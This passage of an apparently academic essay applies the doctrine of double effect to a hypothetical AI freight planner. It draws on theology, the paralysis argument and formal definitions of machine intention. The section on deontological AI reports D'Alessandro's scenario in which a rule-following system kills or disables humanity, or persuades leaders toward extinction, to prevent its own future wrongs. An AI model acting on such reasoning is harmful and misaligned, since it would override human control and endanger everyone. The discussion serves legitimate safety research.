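This reply requires the agent to choose the act for some other reason before finding a use for its side effect. The coffee drinker wants the coffee for a reason unrelated to paperwork, foresees that it will keep her awake, and only then decides to use the time for paperwork. If she drank the coffee in order to stay up and work, she would intend to be awake. A planner could also choose the street because it is the shortest route, and only afterwards notice that hospitals could use the dead pedestrians' organs. But if it scores each possible future as a whole, the value of the organs is already part of its reason for choosing the street.

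Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, finds the reply implausible because God could have made rational animals some other way. Murphy compares this to an inference we make about people. If someone has several equally easy routes to the coffee pot and takes the one that involves treading on your toes, you may reasonably conclude that they meant to tread on them. Murphy accepts the inference for human beings but not for God, who in his view has no reason that requires him to avoid harming creatures. A freight planner does have such a reason. If it sends lorries down a street with pedestrians when an empty street would do just as well, its operators can't use Murphy's reply to explain why.

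### A whole history at once

The philosopher Heath White suggests a different way to defend the claim that God doesn't intend evil. In "Theological Determinism and the 'Authoring Sin' Objection" (2016), he considers the view that God's will settles every detail of the world. White prefers to think of God as outside time, making all of history real in a single act. On this view, God doesn't first bring about a sin and then use it to produce something good, so the sin is not his causal means to the good, even if the good could not exist without it. White concludes that God can intend the good aspects of the world and merely foresee the evil ones.

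Alexander Pruss replied in the same year that an agent who makes something all at once can still reason about means and ends. One part of the work can be there for the sake of another, as Eve's sin might be there to make the redemption fitting. A novelist who kills a grandmother in chapter 3 so that the family will meet at her funeral in chapter 4 intends the death, even if the publisher releases both chapters on the same day. Likewise, the planner in Plan B intends the crash as a means of clearing the road, even if it settles the crash and the deliveries in one calculation.

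Mooney's *Divine Intentions and the Problem of Evil* accepts that God brings about goods *by means of* evils, but argues that God need not intend those means. When you raise your hand, your intention sets off a chain of events in your nerves and muscles. Mooney thinks you don't intend those events, even if you know all about them. He suggests that God might similarly intend a whole world that is good overall. The intention would take effect by itself, and God would merely foresee the evils through which it did so.

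A critic might object that intending a world means intending a long list of things, and that anyone who intends the list intends each item on it. Mooney answers with a case in which God offers you a choice of earthly lives, and the best one includes a serious car accident from which you recover. If you choose that life, it seems more natural to say that you put up with the accident than that you intend it. Perhaps people can intend a whole list without intending every item, or perhaps you intend only to have the best life on offer, whatever is in it.

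The example of the car accident is persuasive, but it doesn't support the comparison with raising a hand as well as Mooney needs. He points out that if scientists turned out to be wrong about how muscles work, nobody would conclude that all our past attempts to raise our hands had failed. That is because a hand can go up in some other way. But a particular world history can't come about without the events in it, because those events make it that history. If God intends exactly this history and one of its murders doesn't happen, he gets a different history. So by Murphy's test, the murder looks like a success condition after all. Mooney's other suggestion, that God intends only "the best possible world", avoids this problem if a better world would have served God's purpose just as well. But then God's purpose is the goodness of the world, and we have to ask again which evils contribute to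 it.

Mooney also has a version for believers who think God leaves some things open. God might decree that one of a large set of worlds should exist, without settling which. A real planner's position is closer to this, because its forecasts would give it a range of futures. A planner that chose such a range could know that about 1,000 people would die later without having selected any particular person's death.

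### God as intending sin

Hart and Hill (2022), in *Does God Intend that Sin Occur?*, think all this effort is unnecessary because the Christian Scriptures depict God as intending particular sins. They admit that most Christian philosophers and theologians have probably disagreed. Aquinas, for example, held that God neither wills evils to be done nor wills them not to be done, but wills to permit them.

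Hart and Hill base their conclusion on the claim that in some cases God has a purpose for the sin. In the Book of Habakkuk, for example, God raises up the Chaldeans, a violent people, as his instrument of judgment. Hart and Hill do not treat foresight as intention. They point out that a fighter pilot who flies faster than sound may be sure of causing a sonic boom without intending to. They also do not think that intending a sin means approving of it. A parent may find the thought of amputating a child's leg abhorrent and still decide to do it to stop gangrene.

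They do not try to refute White and Mooney on purely philosophical grounds, but they do answer a related suggestion, that God's only real aim is to create the best possible world and that Scripture describes separate aims merely to help us understand. They reply that this would make the Bible too misleading. It tells believers that God disciplines them for their own good, and it would be very odd to learn that their improvement was only a by-product of his search for the best world. A reader who doesn't accept the authority of Scripture has no reason to follow them on Habakkuk, but this reply has some force even for that reader. An agent that claims to have aimed only at the whole can't also claim to have aimed at anyone's good in particular. The freight planner's operators could hardly say that it meant to save the 10 patients and then describe the crash as merely part of the future it selected.

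Mooney allows this kind of asymmetry. On his view, God can specifically intend any part of the world he likes in addition to the whole, perhaps every good part and none of the evil ones. That may be believable of a perfectly good God. Anyone else who claims to intend all the good parts of a plan and none of the bad ones needs evidence apart from their own description of it.

### Describing a choice broadly

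Suppose an official asks why the planner staged a fatal crash. Its operators reply that it did not intend the crash. They say it chose future 417, the best available, and merely foresaw that a crash would occur in it.

If choosing a whole leaves all its parts unintended, the operators are right, but any killer could use the same defence by describing his choice broadly enough. The terror bomber could say that he chose the shortest war. Jacobus Arminius, a Dutch theologian born in 1560, objected to a similar argument. Some of his opponents held that God willed that the fall of Adam and Eve should occur but did not will the fall itself. Hart and Hill quote his reply that the distinction is "verbal, and not real".

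Mooney's comparison helps the operators less than it seems to. You don't have to plan the events in your nerves when you raise your hand, and God, as Mooney describes him, doesn't have to look for means either. But the planner has to choose the cars, time the collision and send the instructions, and each of these steps makes sense only if it is trying to produce a crash.

The excuse fits the officials better than the planner. If they pick future 417 from a menu and other systems carry it out, they are much like the person who chooses a life with a car accident in it. But that accident happens to the person who chooses it, and it does not help make the life good. If the officials learn from the plan that the crash is how the lorries get through, they have approved a killing as a means.

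Anyone who wants to use Mooney's view to satisfy double effect faces another difficulty. On that view, God meets the doctrine's condition against intending the bad effect but breaks its condition against using that effect as a means. The operators would break the second condition too, whatever they say about the planner's intentions. Defenders of double effect can therefore close this loophole by insisting on the second condition, but if they read it as purely causal, they face Thomson's problem of the raid that happens to bring victory through the wrong deaths.

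Suppose instead that an agent intends every part of the future it selects. Then double effect doesn't limit what the agent answers for, just as it didn't on the loose reading of what counts as a means. Boyle's argument for the doctrine also fails. Every future the planner could choose includes deaths, even the one in which the lorries stay where they are, so it can't obey a ban on intending death by switching plans.

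Both views mistakenly treat the future as a single object. Pruss's reply to White suggests examining the role each part plays. If future 417 scored well because the lorries got through, and they got through because two people died in a crash, then the planner chose those deaths as a means, however many other things it chose with them. Whether a death is a means depends on the planner's goal, not on the form of the calculation. If its goal is the 10 patients, only the two deaths in Plan B serve it. If its goal is the total number of lives in the whole future, hundreds of deaths may serve it under either plan.

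### Authority, and the laws that tie goods to evils

On Hart and Hill's view, God intends some evils, but they don't conclude that a sufficiently knowledgeable planner may do so too. They grant that God breaks double effect's rules against intending a bad effect and using it as a means, but they think the doctrine may still hold between human beings. They draw on the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards's suggestion that creatures lack the wisdom to be trusted with permitting evil, and that God has never entrusted it to them. On the second point, Hart and Hill say that God may have rights over people's lives that people do not have over one another's.

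Better forecasts would weaken one of the two reasons for the ban, because they would supply much of the wisdom that Edwards thought creatures lacked. If that were the only reason, the ban would gradually stop applying to the planner. But forecasts can't give the planner a right over anyone's life. The city can authorise it to route lorries but not to use two motorists as a roadblock, because the city has no such right to pass on. Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept this, since it requires only that knowing what will happen to people is different from having authority over them.

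God also differs from the planner in his power over the connections between goods and evils. The planner didn't decide that heavy vehicles kill people or that patients need medicine quickly, so it may be telling the truth when it says that it could not get the supplies through without risking lives. On the traditional view, God made the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bullet could not hit its target unless those laws stayed in place, and that God could in principle let people choose evil but stop the choice from having its intended result. It adds that freedom would be a sham if he always did this. God can't say that he had to accept an evil for the sake of a good unless the two are connected by something even he could not change, such as logic.

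So the theological debate is a poor guide to an agent with great foresight but little power, because such an agent can honestly say much more often that a harm was unavoidable. The debate becomes a better guide as the agent's power grows. Suppose the planner also writes the police's rules for closing roads and controls the traffic lights. It could then let the medical lorries through without a crash and hold the pedestrians at the kerb until the lorries had passed. If it leaves the rules and the lights as they are, it has chosen both the deliveries and their connection to the deaths.

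## Whether weighing side effects stays manageable as foresight grows

Double effect forbids the staged crash in Plan B, but Plan A must still pass the proportionality test, so the planner has to justify 1,002 deaths that it foresees but does not intend. Some philosophers think that if harms count for more than benefits, nobody could meet such a demand, even with ordinary human foresight. They use this to argue against the belief that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. One promising reply is to restrict that belief to intended harm, but this has a drawback.

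### The butterfly on its branch

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked in 1972 whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Laura Cannon later wondered how a butterfly would feel if it understood this, and whether some butterflies would sit paralysed on their branches to avoid causing such harm. Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, argues that anyone who accepts a constraint on harming ought to be just as paralysed:

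1. Anyone who stays alive will act in ways that eventually change the world dramatically. Even a hermit who only tends a garden makes millions of movements in a lifetime.
2. Some of these changes will kill people and others will save people. There is no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, or the reverse.
3. Under a constraint, an equal or slightly greater benefit can't justify a harm.
4. Any plausible constraint covers some harms that are unintended, distant and done to unknown people.
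5. So the rescues can't justify the deaths. Adding the agent's own survival to the benefits doesn't help, since nobody may kill a number of people just to save the same number of others and themselves.
6. So everyone is morally required to waste away or end their own life.

Nye thinks this conclusion is absurd, and infers that there are no constraints on harming. Kagan and others had already argued that *absolute* constraints lead to paralysis, because almost anything a person does carries some risk of killing. Defenders could reply to them that a constraint applies only above a certain probability of harm, but this doesn't answer Nye, because the butterfly effects of a whole lifetime will almost certainly kill someone.

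The fourth step is harder to resist than it may look, because it requires only that a few distant harms be hard to justify. Suppose a person's life leads to 1,000 distant deaths and 1,000 distant rescues, and only 100 of the deaths fall under the constraint. Offsetting the other 900 deaths takes 900 of the rescues. That leaves 100 rescues to justify the 100 deaths under the constraint, which need more than an equal benefit.

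### The Dice of Fortuna

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar conclusion from how easily people change who is born, rather than from chaos theory, which they consider a distraction. A shopper driving to the supermarket slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person may be born, and the shopper is then partly the cause of everything that person does.

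Any shopping trip may have this effect, and the effects multiply with every generation. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every 1,000 are fatal. At that rate, about one in 100 of the new motorists will be in a fatal crash. Other crashes won't happen because the drivers who would have caused them were never born.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to a gamble with the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice sealed in a box. If you shake the box, a roll below the average saves someone's life and any other roll kills someone. You get $1 either way. They think anyone who accepts the usual constraints should not shake the box, because neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing. A trip to the supermarket is the same gamble, except that you get groceries instead of the dollar.

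The argument requires both the claim that doing harm is worse than allowing it and the claim that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for giving an equal benefit. The second claim is needed because someone who drives to the shops does good as well as harm. MacAskill and Mogensen support it with a case from Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying in a jeep to save five people from the tide, and the only quick route is a narrow path where the jeep would kill someone. Most people think the driver must stop, although driving on would actively save five lives.

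Finally, MacAskill and Mogensen argue that doing good is not more important than letting good happen. If you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved. So a person who stays at home loses nothing by merely allowing good things to happen, and avoids the special objection to doing harm. This implies that people should do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen regard as a reason to doubt the usual constraints, not as advice.

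### Letting distant harms and benefits cancel

Double effect could avoid this problem. In a 2021 blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Richard Yetter Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might cover only the harms people intend or use as a means. Shoppers whose trips lead to distant crashes do neither, so those harms would matter only if they outweighed the benefits. Since the distant harms and benefits are expected to be equal, they cancel, and the shopper can decide based on the groceries alone.

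The same reasoning seems to permit shaking the box for a dollar. The death would be a side effect, and the odds of killing and saving are roughly even, so the dollar is enough to favor shaking it. A defender of double effect can reply that a dollar is not a grave enough reason to risk someone's life. But a pint of milk isn't a grave enough reason either, so the defender has to explain why the shopper may go out for one.

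Chappell sees another problem. Most people who believe in constraints also want to forbid the jeep driver from killing one person to save five, and that death would be a side effect too. He suspects that their intuitions depend on how noticeable the victim is. People find it harder to ignore someone lying on the path than a stranger who will die in a crash decades from now. If being noticeable is a poor reason to give a harm more weight, then constraints that protect the person on the path are also in doubt.

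### Four deaths or one

Nye anticipates the double-effect reply and tests it with a case he calls *Less Harmful Transplant*. Five people are dying of organ failure. You can save them by taking the organs of one healthy person, or by fetching drugs along a road where you will run over four healthy people who are trapped there. A rule that makes only intended harm harder to justify implies that you should run over the four.

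In *Less Harmful Terrorism*, terrorists are about to kill five people with a cannon. Your bombs will destroy the cannon's ammunition and kill bystanders, whose deaths would make the terrorists surrender. Either effect would save the five. A mind-reading demigod will protect three of the four bystanders if you intend to kill one of them. If you intend only to destroy the ammunition, all four will die. Nye assumes you can take a pill that gives you either intention, and thinks it would be preposterously narcissistic to kill three more people just to avoid intending to kill one.

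Kamm's exception for victims who would otherwise have died as a side effect could help a defender of double effect with the bombing, because the one who dies is among the four, but not with the transplant, because the healthy person whose organs you would take is not one of the people in the road. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine* (2015) argues that the exception can't defend double effect against cases of this kind.

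FitzPatrick might say that running over the four constitutes killing them, so their deaths are intended after all. Nye replies with a case in which a giant who wants to eat the four will fetch the drugs if you tell him where they are hiding. Telling him doesn't constitute killing them, but if it is just as certain to lead to their deaths, Nye thinks it is no easier to justify than running them over.

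In *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, Nye (2014) makes eleven changes to an apparently permissible case of harm as a side effect, turning it into an apparently impermissible case of harm as a means. He considers each change as irrelevant as the victims' skin colour. A defender of the distinction might reply that changes can matter together even if none matters alone. But the defender would still have to explain why the transplant is worse than running over four people, without relying on the distinction Nye is challenging.

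### How much a side effect can count

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a plan passes the proportionality test if the number of people it saves, divided by the number it kills, is at least the harm weight for side effects. The numbers here are illustrative, since neither Nye nor MacAskill and Mogensen fix a harm weight.

On the old forecast, Plan A saves 10 people and kills 2, so its ratio of lives saved to lives lost is 5. On the better forecast, it saves 1,010 and kills 1,002, so the ratio is about 1.008. If the forecast adds *N* later deaths and *N* later rescues, the ratio is (10 + *N*) / (2 + *N*). As *N* grows, the ratio gets closer to 1, although the net gain is always 8 lives.

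| Harm weight for side effects | Plan A, old forecast | Plan A, better forecast | Most later deaths Plan A can have and still pass, if an equal number of rescues accompanies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | Passes | No limit |
| 1.01 | Passes | Fails | 798 |
| 1.1 | Passes | Fails | 78 |
| 2 | Passes | Fails | 6 |
| 5 | Passes | Fails | 0 |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | None |

Any harm weight above 1 will forbid the plan if the planner sees far enough. Double effect therefore limits the planner's burden only if side effects have a weight of about 1. But that weight permits the jeep driver to kill one person to save five, which only a weight above 5 would forbid. On the old forecast, Plan A had the same ratio of benefit to harm as the jeep case, so anyone who thinks the driver must stop should have rejected Plan A even then.

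Nye's transplant case gives a reason to weight side effects more heavily. Running over four people to save five has a ratio of 1.25, so it is recommended under double effect only if the harm weight for side effects is 1.25 or less. Someone who chooses a weight of 2 can forbid both the transplant and the drive, and so avoid the embarrassment of forbidding the first while recommending the second. But a weight of 2 also rules out Plan A on the better forecast. No single weight avoids both problems, so a defender has to accept one of them or find a reason to count distant deaths differently.

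*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether most believers in constraints need a weight high enough to cause paralysis. Most of these believers think having children is permissible, though it has the same mixture of unpredictable harms and benefits as delaying someone else's conception. The essay also suggests the benefits may greatly outnumber the harms, since many people live long and mostly pain-free lives. This is a fair challenge to the general argument, but it can't justify Plan A, whose later deaths and rescues are equal by assumption.

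### Giving distant deaths less weight

One option is to keep a high weight for nearby side effects and ignore most distant ones, but the discount would have to be very large. With a harm weight of 2, Plan A passes only if at most 6 of the 1,000 later deaths count, along with an equal number of later rescues. Ignoring 90% of the later deaths and rescues would still leave 100 of each, and the ratio of rescues to deaths would be about 1.08, well below the required 2.

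Causal distance alone is a poor reason to discount a harm. Nye imagines that you can save five people from drowning by driving over either of two platforms. The first crushes one person, and the second sets off a chain of hundreds of mechanical steps that crushes four. It would be ridiculous to choose the second because its chain is longer. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you know that a particular member of the audience will die if you press its button, you harm that person by pressing it, however complicated the machinery is.

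In another of Nye's cases, you can stop a dictator from shooting five people either by shooting one innocent person yourself or by pressing a button that sends robots to kill four people chosen from a database of everyone in the world. Not knowing the names of the four is no reason to prefer their deaths to the death of the one.

It is more plausible to give less weight to harms that pass through other people's choices, which include many of the later deaths resulting from the planner's actions. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If the trader refuses, a competitor will sell them instead. They think the trader should still refuse, which suggests that people can do harm through someone else's decisions.

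The forum essay offers a closer comparison to rerouting a lorry than selling weapons to a murderer. You cut off another driver, Eric, who is on his way to rob a bank, and the few minutes' delay changes how the robbery happens. You have not harmed the bank's staff, even if you knew what Eric was planning. The comparison works well when the same people would suffer much the same harm anyway, but it fits the freight planner less well because the 1,000 people who die after the rerouting would otherwise have lived. If your delay meant that Eric shot a cashier who would have been on her break, and you knew this when you cut him off, it would be much harder to say that she was none of your concern.

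### Whose risk goes up

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, thinks Charlotte Unruh has the right answer to the paralysis argument. In a 2023 article, Unruh argues that if behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it, other things being equal. A trip to the supermarket is as likely to save any particular stranger as to kill them, so it raises nobody's risk and the special objection to doing harm doesn't apply.

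MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a related reply and reject it with a case from Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will prevent it from braking if running someone over would save a greater number of patients inside. Everyone is as likely as anyone else to need the ambulance or to be in its way, so buying it could improve everyone's chances. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be impermissible for the community to use it.

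The purchase may reduce everyone's risk, but the ambulance's later decision not to brake greatly increases the risk to the pedestrian in front of it. So Unruh's principle need not excuse that decision. Whether a constraint can apply to a machine also matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's view that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, although reasons based on the agent's point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences.

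The freight planner is in the ambulance's position. If its forecast gives only totals, rerouting the lorries barely changes each person's risk of an early death, and Unruh's principle excuses the later deaths from the stricter standard. If the forecast identifies the 1,000 people, the planner knows that rerouting raises each one's risk from almost zero to near certainty, so the principle no longer applies to them. The principle therefore protects an ordinary shopper, but not an agent with enough foresight to identify the people who will die.

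A commenter on the forum essay warns that this kind of view could encourage people not to find out who will be harmed. The city could show the planner the totals and hide the names. That might do no damage if warning one victim would only shift the death to someone else, since the names would then be useless. It would be terrible on the building site, where the five workers could stay at home once they were identified. The city could not always tell which kind of case it was in without looking at the names.

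### Whether standing still is innocent

The paralysis argument rests on the premise that people who keep still merely allow what follows. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this isn't always true. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you kill her by keeping still. They think such cases are unusual and that their critics need to show that ordinary stillness is similar.

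The freight planner already runs the city's lorries, and keeping them on their old routes is an instruction it sends. Suppose the later deaths on those routes therefore count as harms the planner does. With a harm weight of 2 for side effects, Plan A scores 2,004 (2 × 1,002). On the old routes, the planner causes 1,000 later deaths and allows 10 patients to die, whose deaths count once each, so the score is 2,010 (2 × 1,000 + 10). The lower score is better, so Plan A passes.

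The 1,000 later deaths now appear on both sides, so they cancel out whatever their weight. The planner has to compare only the 2 pedestrians with the 10 patients, as it did on the old forecast. If an intended death has a weight of 20, Plan B scores 2,040 and still fails. With this way of counting, double effect still separates the two plans, and the planner does not need to give side effects a weight of 1.

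MacAskill and Mogensen could answer that the planner can also keep still by leaving the lorries in the depot and shutting itself down. If a shutdown merely allows deaths, each of those deaths counts once. With a harm weight of 2, shutting down would then look better than Plan A unless it let about twice as many people die. Some theories of doing and allowing support this answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that withdrawing help merely allows harm if the agent provided the help and the help requires continued effort. The planner provides the deliveries, and they stop as soon as it shuts down.

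This solution depends on whether shutting down is an option and whether it counts as allowing harm. It works best for choices between plans that all involve running the lorries, but it doesn't explain why the planner may run them at all.

### Searching for better plans

Shoppers can't predict the distant effects of their choices, so they can only expect the harms and benefits to balance. A planner that can predict such effects will often find that the harms and benefits don't balance, and it can search for a plan that prevents more deaths than it causes. The doctrine of double effect already includes a duty to consider less harmful alternatives, which supports such a search.

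How much the search helps depends on how the effects vary. Suppose each route leads to an average of 1,000 later deaths and 1,000 later rescues, all occurring independently. The two numbers would typically differ by about 45. The best of a million routes might have around 1,109 rescues and 891 deaths. Including the 10 patients Plan A saves and the 2 pedestrians it kills, that route would save 1,119 people and kill 893, for a net gain of 226 lives, compared with 8 for an average route.

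This would be a huge improvement, but its ratio is only about 1.25, so it would still fail with a harm weight of 2. To reach a ratio of 2 by chance, the planner would need a difference about 15 times the typical one. Real deaths are not independent, since a war or an epidemic can kill thousands of people together. A route that prevented a war could easily pass, but then the planner would be choosing a delivery route mainly because it prevents a war. Selecting routes for their later rescues also makes it more likely that some of the later deaths serve the planner's goal, and so count as means.

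MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to try to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The benefits might then be large enough to justify the distant harms. They accept that this makes morality extremely demanding, because almost everything a person does would have to serve future generations. The planner has no free time to give up, but the city might have to accept that its hospitals get supplies only when the delivery is good for people centuries from now.

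The forum essay argues that even this solution fails, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long future full of suffering more likely, and a strong bias against causing harm would rule out taking that risk. This is a serious problem for people, who can't tell which long future they are helping to bring about. It would be less serious for an agent that could tell, since it could support the good future and avoid the bad one.

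### An AI that follows deontological rules

D’Alessandro argues that standard deontological rules, which restrict harm even when it would produce a better result, would not make an advanced AI system especially safe. He calls a system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and focuses on extreme harms such as human extinction. A system could faithfully follow a respectable moral theory and still be unsafe in this sense.

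His main worry comes from the same bias against causing harm. Everyone who is born will suffer pain and cause some to others. If harms count for much more than benefits, a system might conclude that it is wrong to create new people or help anyone else create them. The paralysis argument would lead the system to avoid doing almost anything.

Such a system might just switch itself off, but D’Alessandro points out that people would probably replace one that refused so many requests. He is more concerned about a system that takes precautions against its own future wrongdoing. Suppose it expects people to use it to help create 10<sup>23</sup> new beings. If it wants to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, it may decide to kill or disable the roughly 10 billion people who could make it help. Even if it refuses to commit any wrong along the way, it could still try to persuade a small group of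 leaders that humanity should die out.

An absolute ban on dangerous acts wouldn't solve the problem, because almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, and the system would be unable to act. If the ban applied only above a certain level of risk, the system would have no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. D'Alessandro also considers reducing the bias, so that a harm counts for only twice as much as an equal benefit. That weight is still too high for the freight planner. D'Alessandro thinks it might permit having children, but that the theory would begin to look like consequentialism.

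D'Alessandro's argument doesn't depend on whether the system intends the harms, so adding double effect would change some of his results. An absolute ban on intended killing would stop the system from killing people to prevent its own future wrongs, but not from persuading them to have no more children, which requires no deaths. But if side effects have a weight of 1, the system also loses much of its reason to oppose having children, because it doesn't intend the pain in the lives it helps to create.

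The same weight of 1 gives very little protection against large unintended harms. A system could begin a project that it expects to kill 4 billion people as a side effect, so long as the project would save slightly more than 4 billion others and no alternative would do as well with less harm. D'Alessandro's reasons for putting safety before morality apply whether or not the system intends the deaths. Nobody can undo a catastrophe on that scale, and nobody can be certain that the system has the right moral rules or is applying them correctly.

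Developers could set a separate limit on unintended deaths, above which a plan would need human approval. A simple count would not work for a far-sighted agent, because a limit of 1,000 foreseen deaths would stop every plan the freight planner has, including leaving the lorries on their old routes. The limit would have to depend on how much worse a plan could make things than the alternatives, and the developers would have to choose those alternatives.

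## Whether an AI system's intentions can be told from its forecasts

A reviewer who rejects plans with too many foreseen deaths needs only the planner's forecasts. Enforcing double effect's ban on intended harm also requires finding out what the planner is aiming at, because two planners with the same forecast could pick the same plan for different reasons. One early attempt to program the doctrine took the machine's intentions as given. Other researchers have tried to infer them from how the machine chooses.

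### Double effect as a program

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) translated the doctrine's four traditional conditions into formal logic so that a theorem-proving program could check whether an action meets them. They made the proportionality test numerical by requiring the benefits to exceed the harms by more than a set amount.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a further condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice, but left it for later because it requires difficult reasoning about hypothetical situations. Engineers could build a new system around their other conditions or add them to an existing system as a checking layer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used them to simulate trolley-style scenarios that psychologists had put to people.

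To decide whether a harm is a means, the program deletes from its description of the world every statement about the people and things involved in the harm. It then checks whether the benefit still follows. If it deletes the two pedestrians from Plan A, the supplies still reach the hospitals, so the pedestrians' deaths are a side effect. If it deletes the two motorists from Plan B, there is no crash and the road stays blocked, so the motorists' deaths are a means.

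This method works for the standard cases, but it removes the whole person rather than just the harm. Suppose a lorry driver has a fatal heart attack on the way and a colleague finishes the journey. Without the driver, the lorry would never have left the depot, so the program counts the death as a means of delivering the supplies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect.

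The programmers also choose a time horizon, and the program ignores any effects beyond it. Plan A causes 2 deaths within one week and 1,002 within several decades. The proportionality test gives the same result over either horizon, because it subtracts harms from benefits and Plan A nets +8. The ban on harmful means is harder to satisfy, because it rules out an action if any harm within the horizon leads to any benefit, even one the agent never aimed at. If just one of the 1,000 people who die later donates a kidney that saves someone, Plan A fails. Leaving the lorries on their old routes would probably fail for the same reason. So a program that handles trolley problems well would stop a far-sighted planner from doing anything, unless the programmers kept the horizon short.

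A more basic limitation of the ban on intending harm is that the program can only check a statement that the agent intends a certain effect. Someone has to supply the statement or a way to derive it.

### What a forecast can establish

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew on criminal law to define intent for machines. To intend anything, a machine needs, among other things, a choice of actions, a causal model to predict their results, and a preference for some results over others.

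Investigators may be able to inspect a machine's predictions directly, whereas a jury has to infer what a human defendant foresaw. This makes oblique intention, the legal term for harm foreseen as nearly certain, much easier to establish. Ashton points out that a court needn't identify the machine's goal, as long as the machine had one and the harm was an almost certain side effect of pursuing it. But some machines have no such predictions to inspect, because they learn which actions lead to reward without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause.

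Ashton also deals with plans that will probably fail. Suppose the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money uses an unreliable bomb. The passengers will probably live, but they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Ashton counts the deaths as obliquely intended because they are nearly certain *if the plan succeeds*. The same rule would cover a freight plan that has a 1 in 5 chance of getting the lorries through but would certainly kill someone if it did.

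Direct intention is harder to establish from forecasts, but Ashton's definition makes it too easy. Under that definition, a machine directly intends a result if it explicitly aims at the result or if it could have chosen another action that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second condition with the example of someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, since we don't need a confession to know what the shooter was trying to do. But the planner could have left the lorries where they were, which would have been less likely to kill the two pedestrians. So it directly intends their deaths under Plan A and, by the same reasoning, the other 1,000. Ashton concedes that a self-driving car that used this definition to avoid bad outcomes might never leave the garage.

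The *intention quotient* in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) has a similar weakness. It is meant for investigating accidents, and it measures where the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did, falls between the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have brought about. This is useful evidence if a car had many chances to avoid a pedestrian and took none of them. But Plan A makes the pedestrians' deaths certain, so the planner gets the highest possible score for intending them.

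### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

A better approach is to ask what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants an inheritance, and Rufus is in the way. Louis intends only Rufus's death, because he wouldn't have planted the bomb if it had made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it even if Sibella had been certain to survive.

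The simple version of this test fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and would plant the bomb to kill either of them. Taking away its effect on either one alone would not stop him, so by this test he would intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest group of outcomes that together account for the choice.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without using intention. How blameworthy an agent is for an outcome depends on how much more likely its action made that outcome than some alternative would have, and the blame is reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome to the agent. Once the planner can name the 1,000 people who will die later, it is about as blameworthy as possible for each of those deaths, before any reduction for burden. Choosing not to run the forecast might not reduce its blame, because a judge may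 use the probabilities the agent *should* have had. Their example is a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed the most useful version of the test. On their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends them to grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intends to get it. But he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

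In symbols, let *EU*(*p*) be the score the agent expects from plan *p*. It intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative plan *q* such that

*EU*(*p*) ≤ *EU*(*q*, with *Y* fixed as *p* would have left it)

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. The requirement that the set be as small as possible stops Bob from intending the damage to the car along with the insurance payment. The full definition also takes account of circumstances. If a viewer falls asleep with a video app running, the app may get credit for the viewing time, but it doesn't intend that viewing, because nothing it showed could have made a difference.

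### The test applied to the freight plans

Suppose the planner's score is the number of people it saves minus the number it kills. On the old forecast, both plans score 8, and the test gives these results:

| Plan | Outcome guaranteed | Alternative | Alternative's score with the guarantee | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 10 patients live | Leave the lorries on their old routes | 10 | Yes |
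| A | The 2 pedestrians die | Leave the lorries on their old routes | −2 | No |
| B | The 10 patients live | Use the same road but stage no crash | 10 | Yes |
| B | The 2 motorists die | Use the same road but stage no crash | 8 | Yes |

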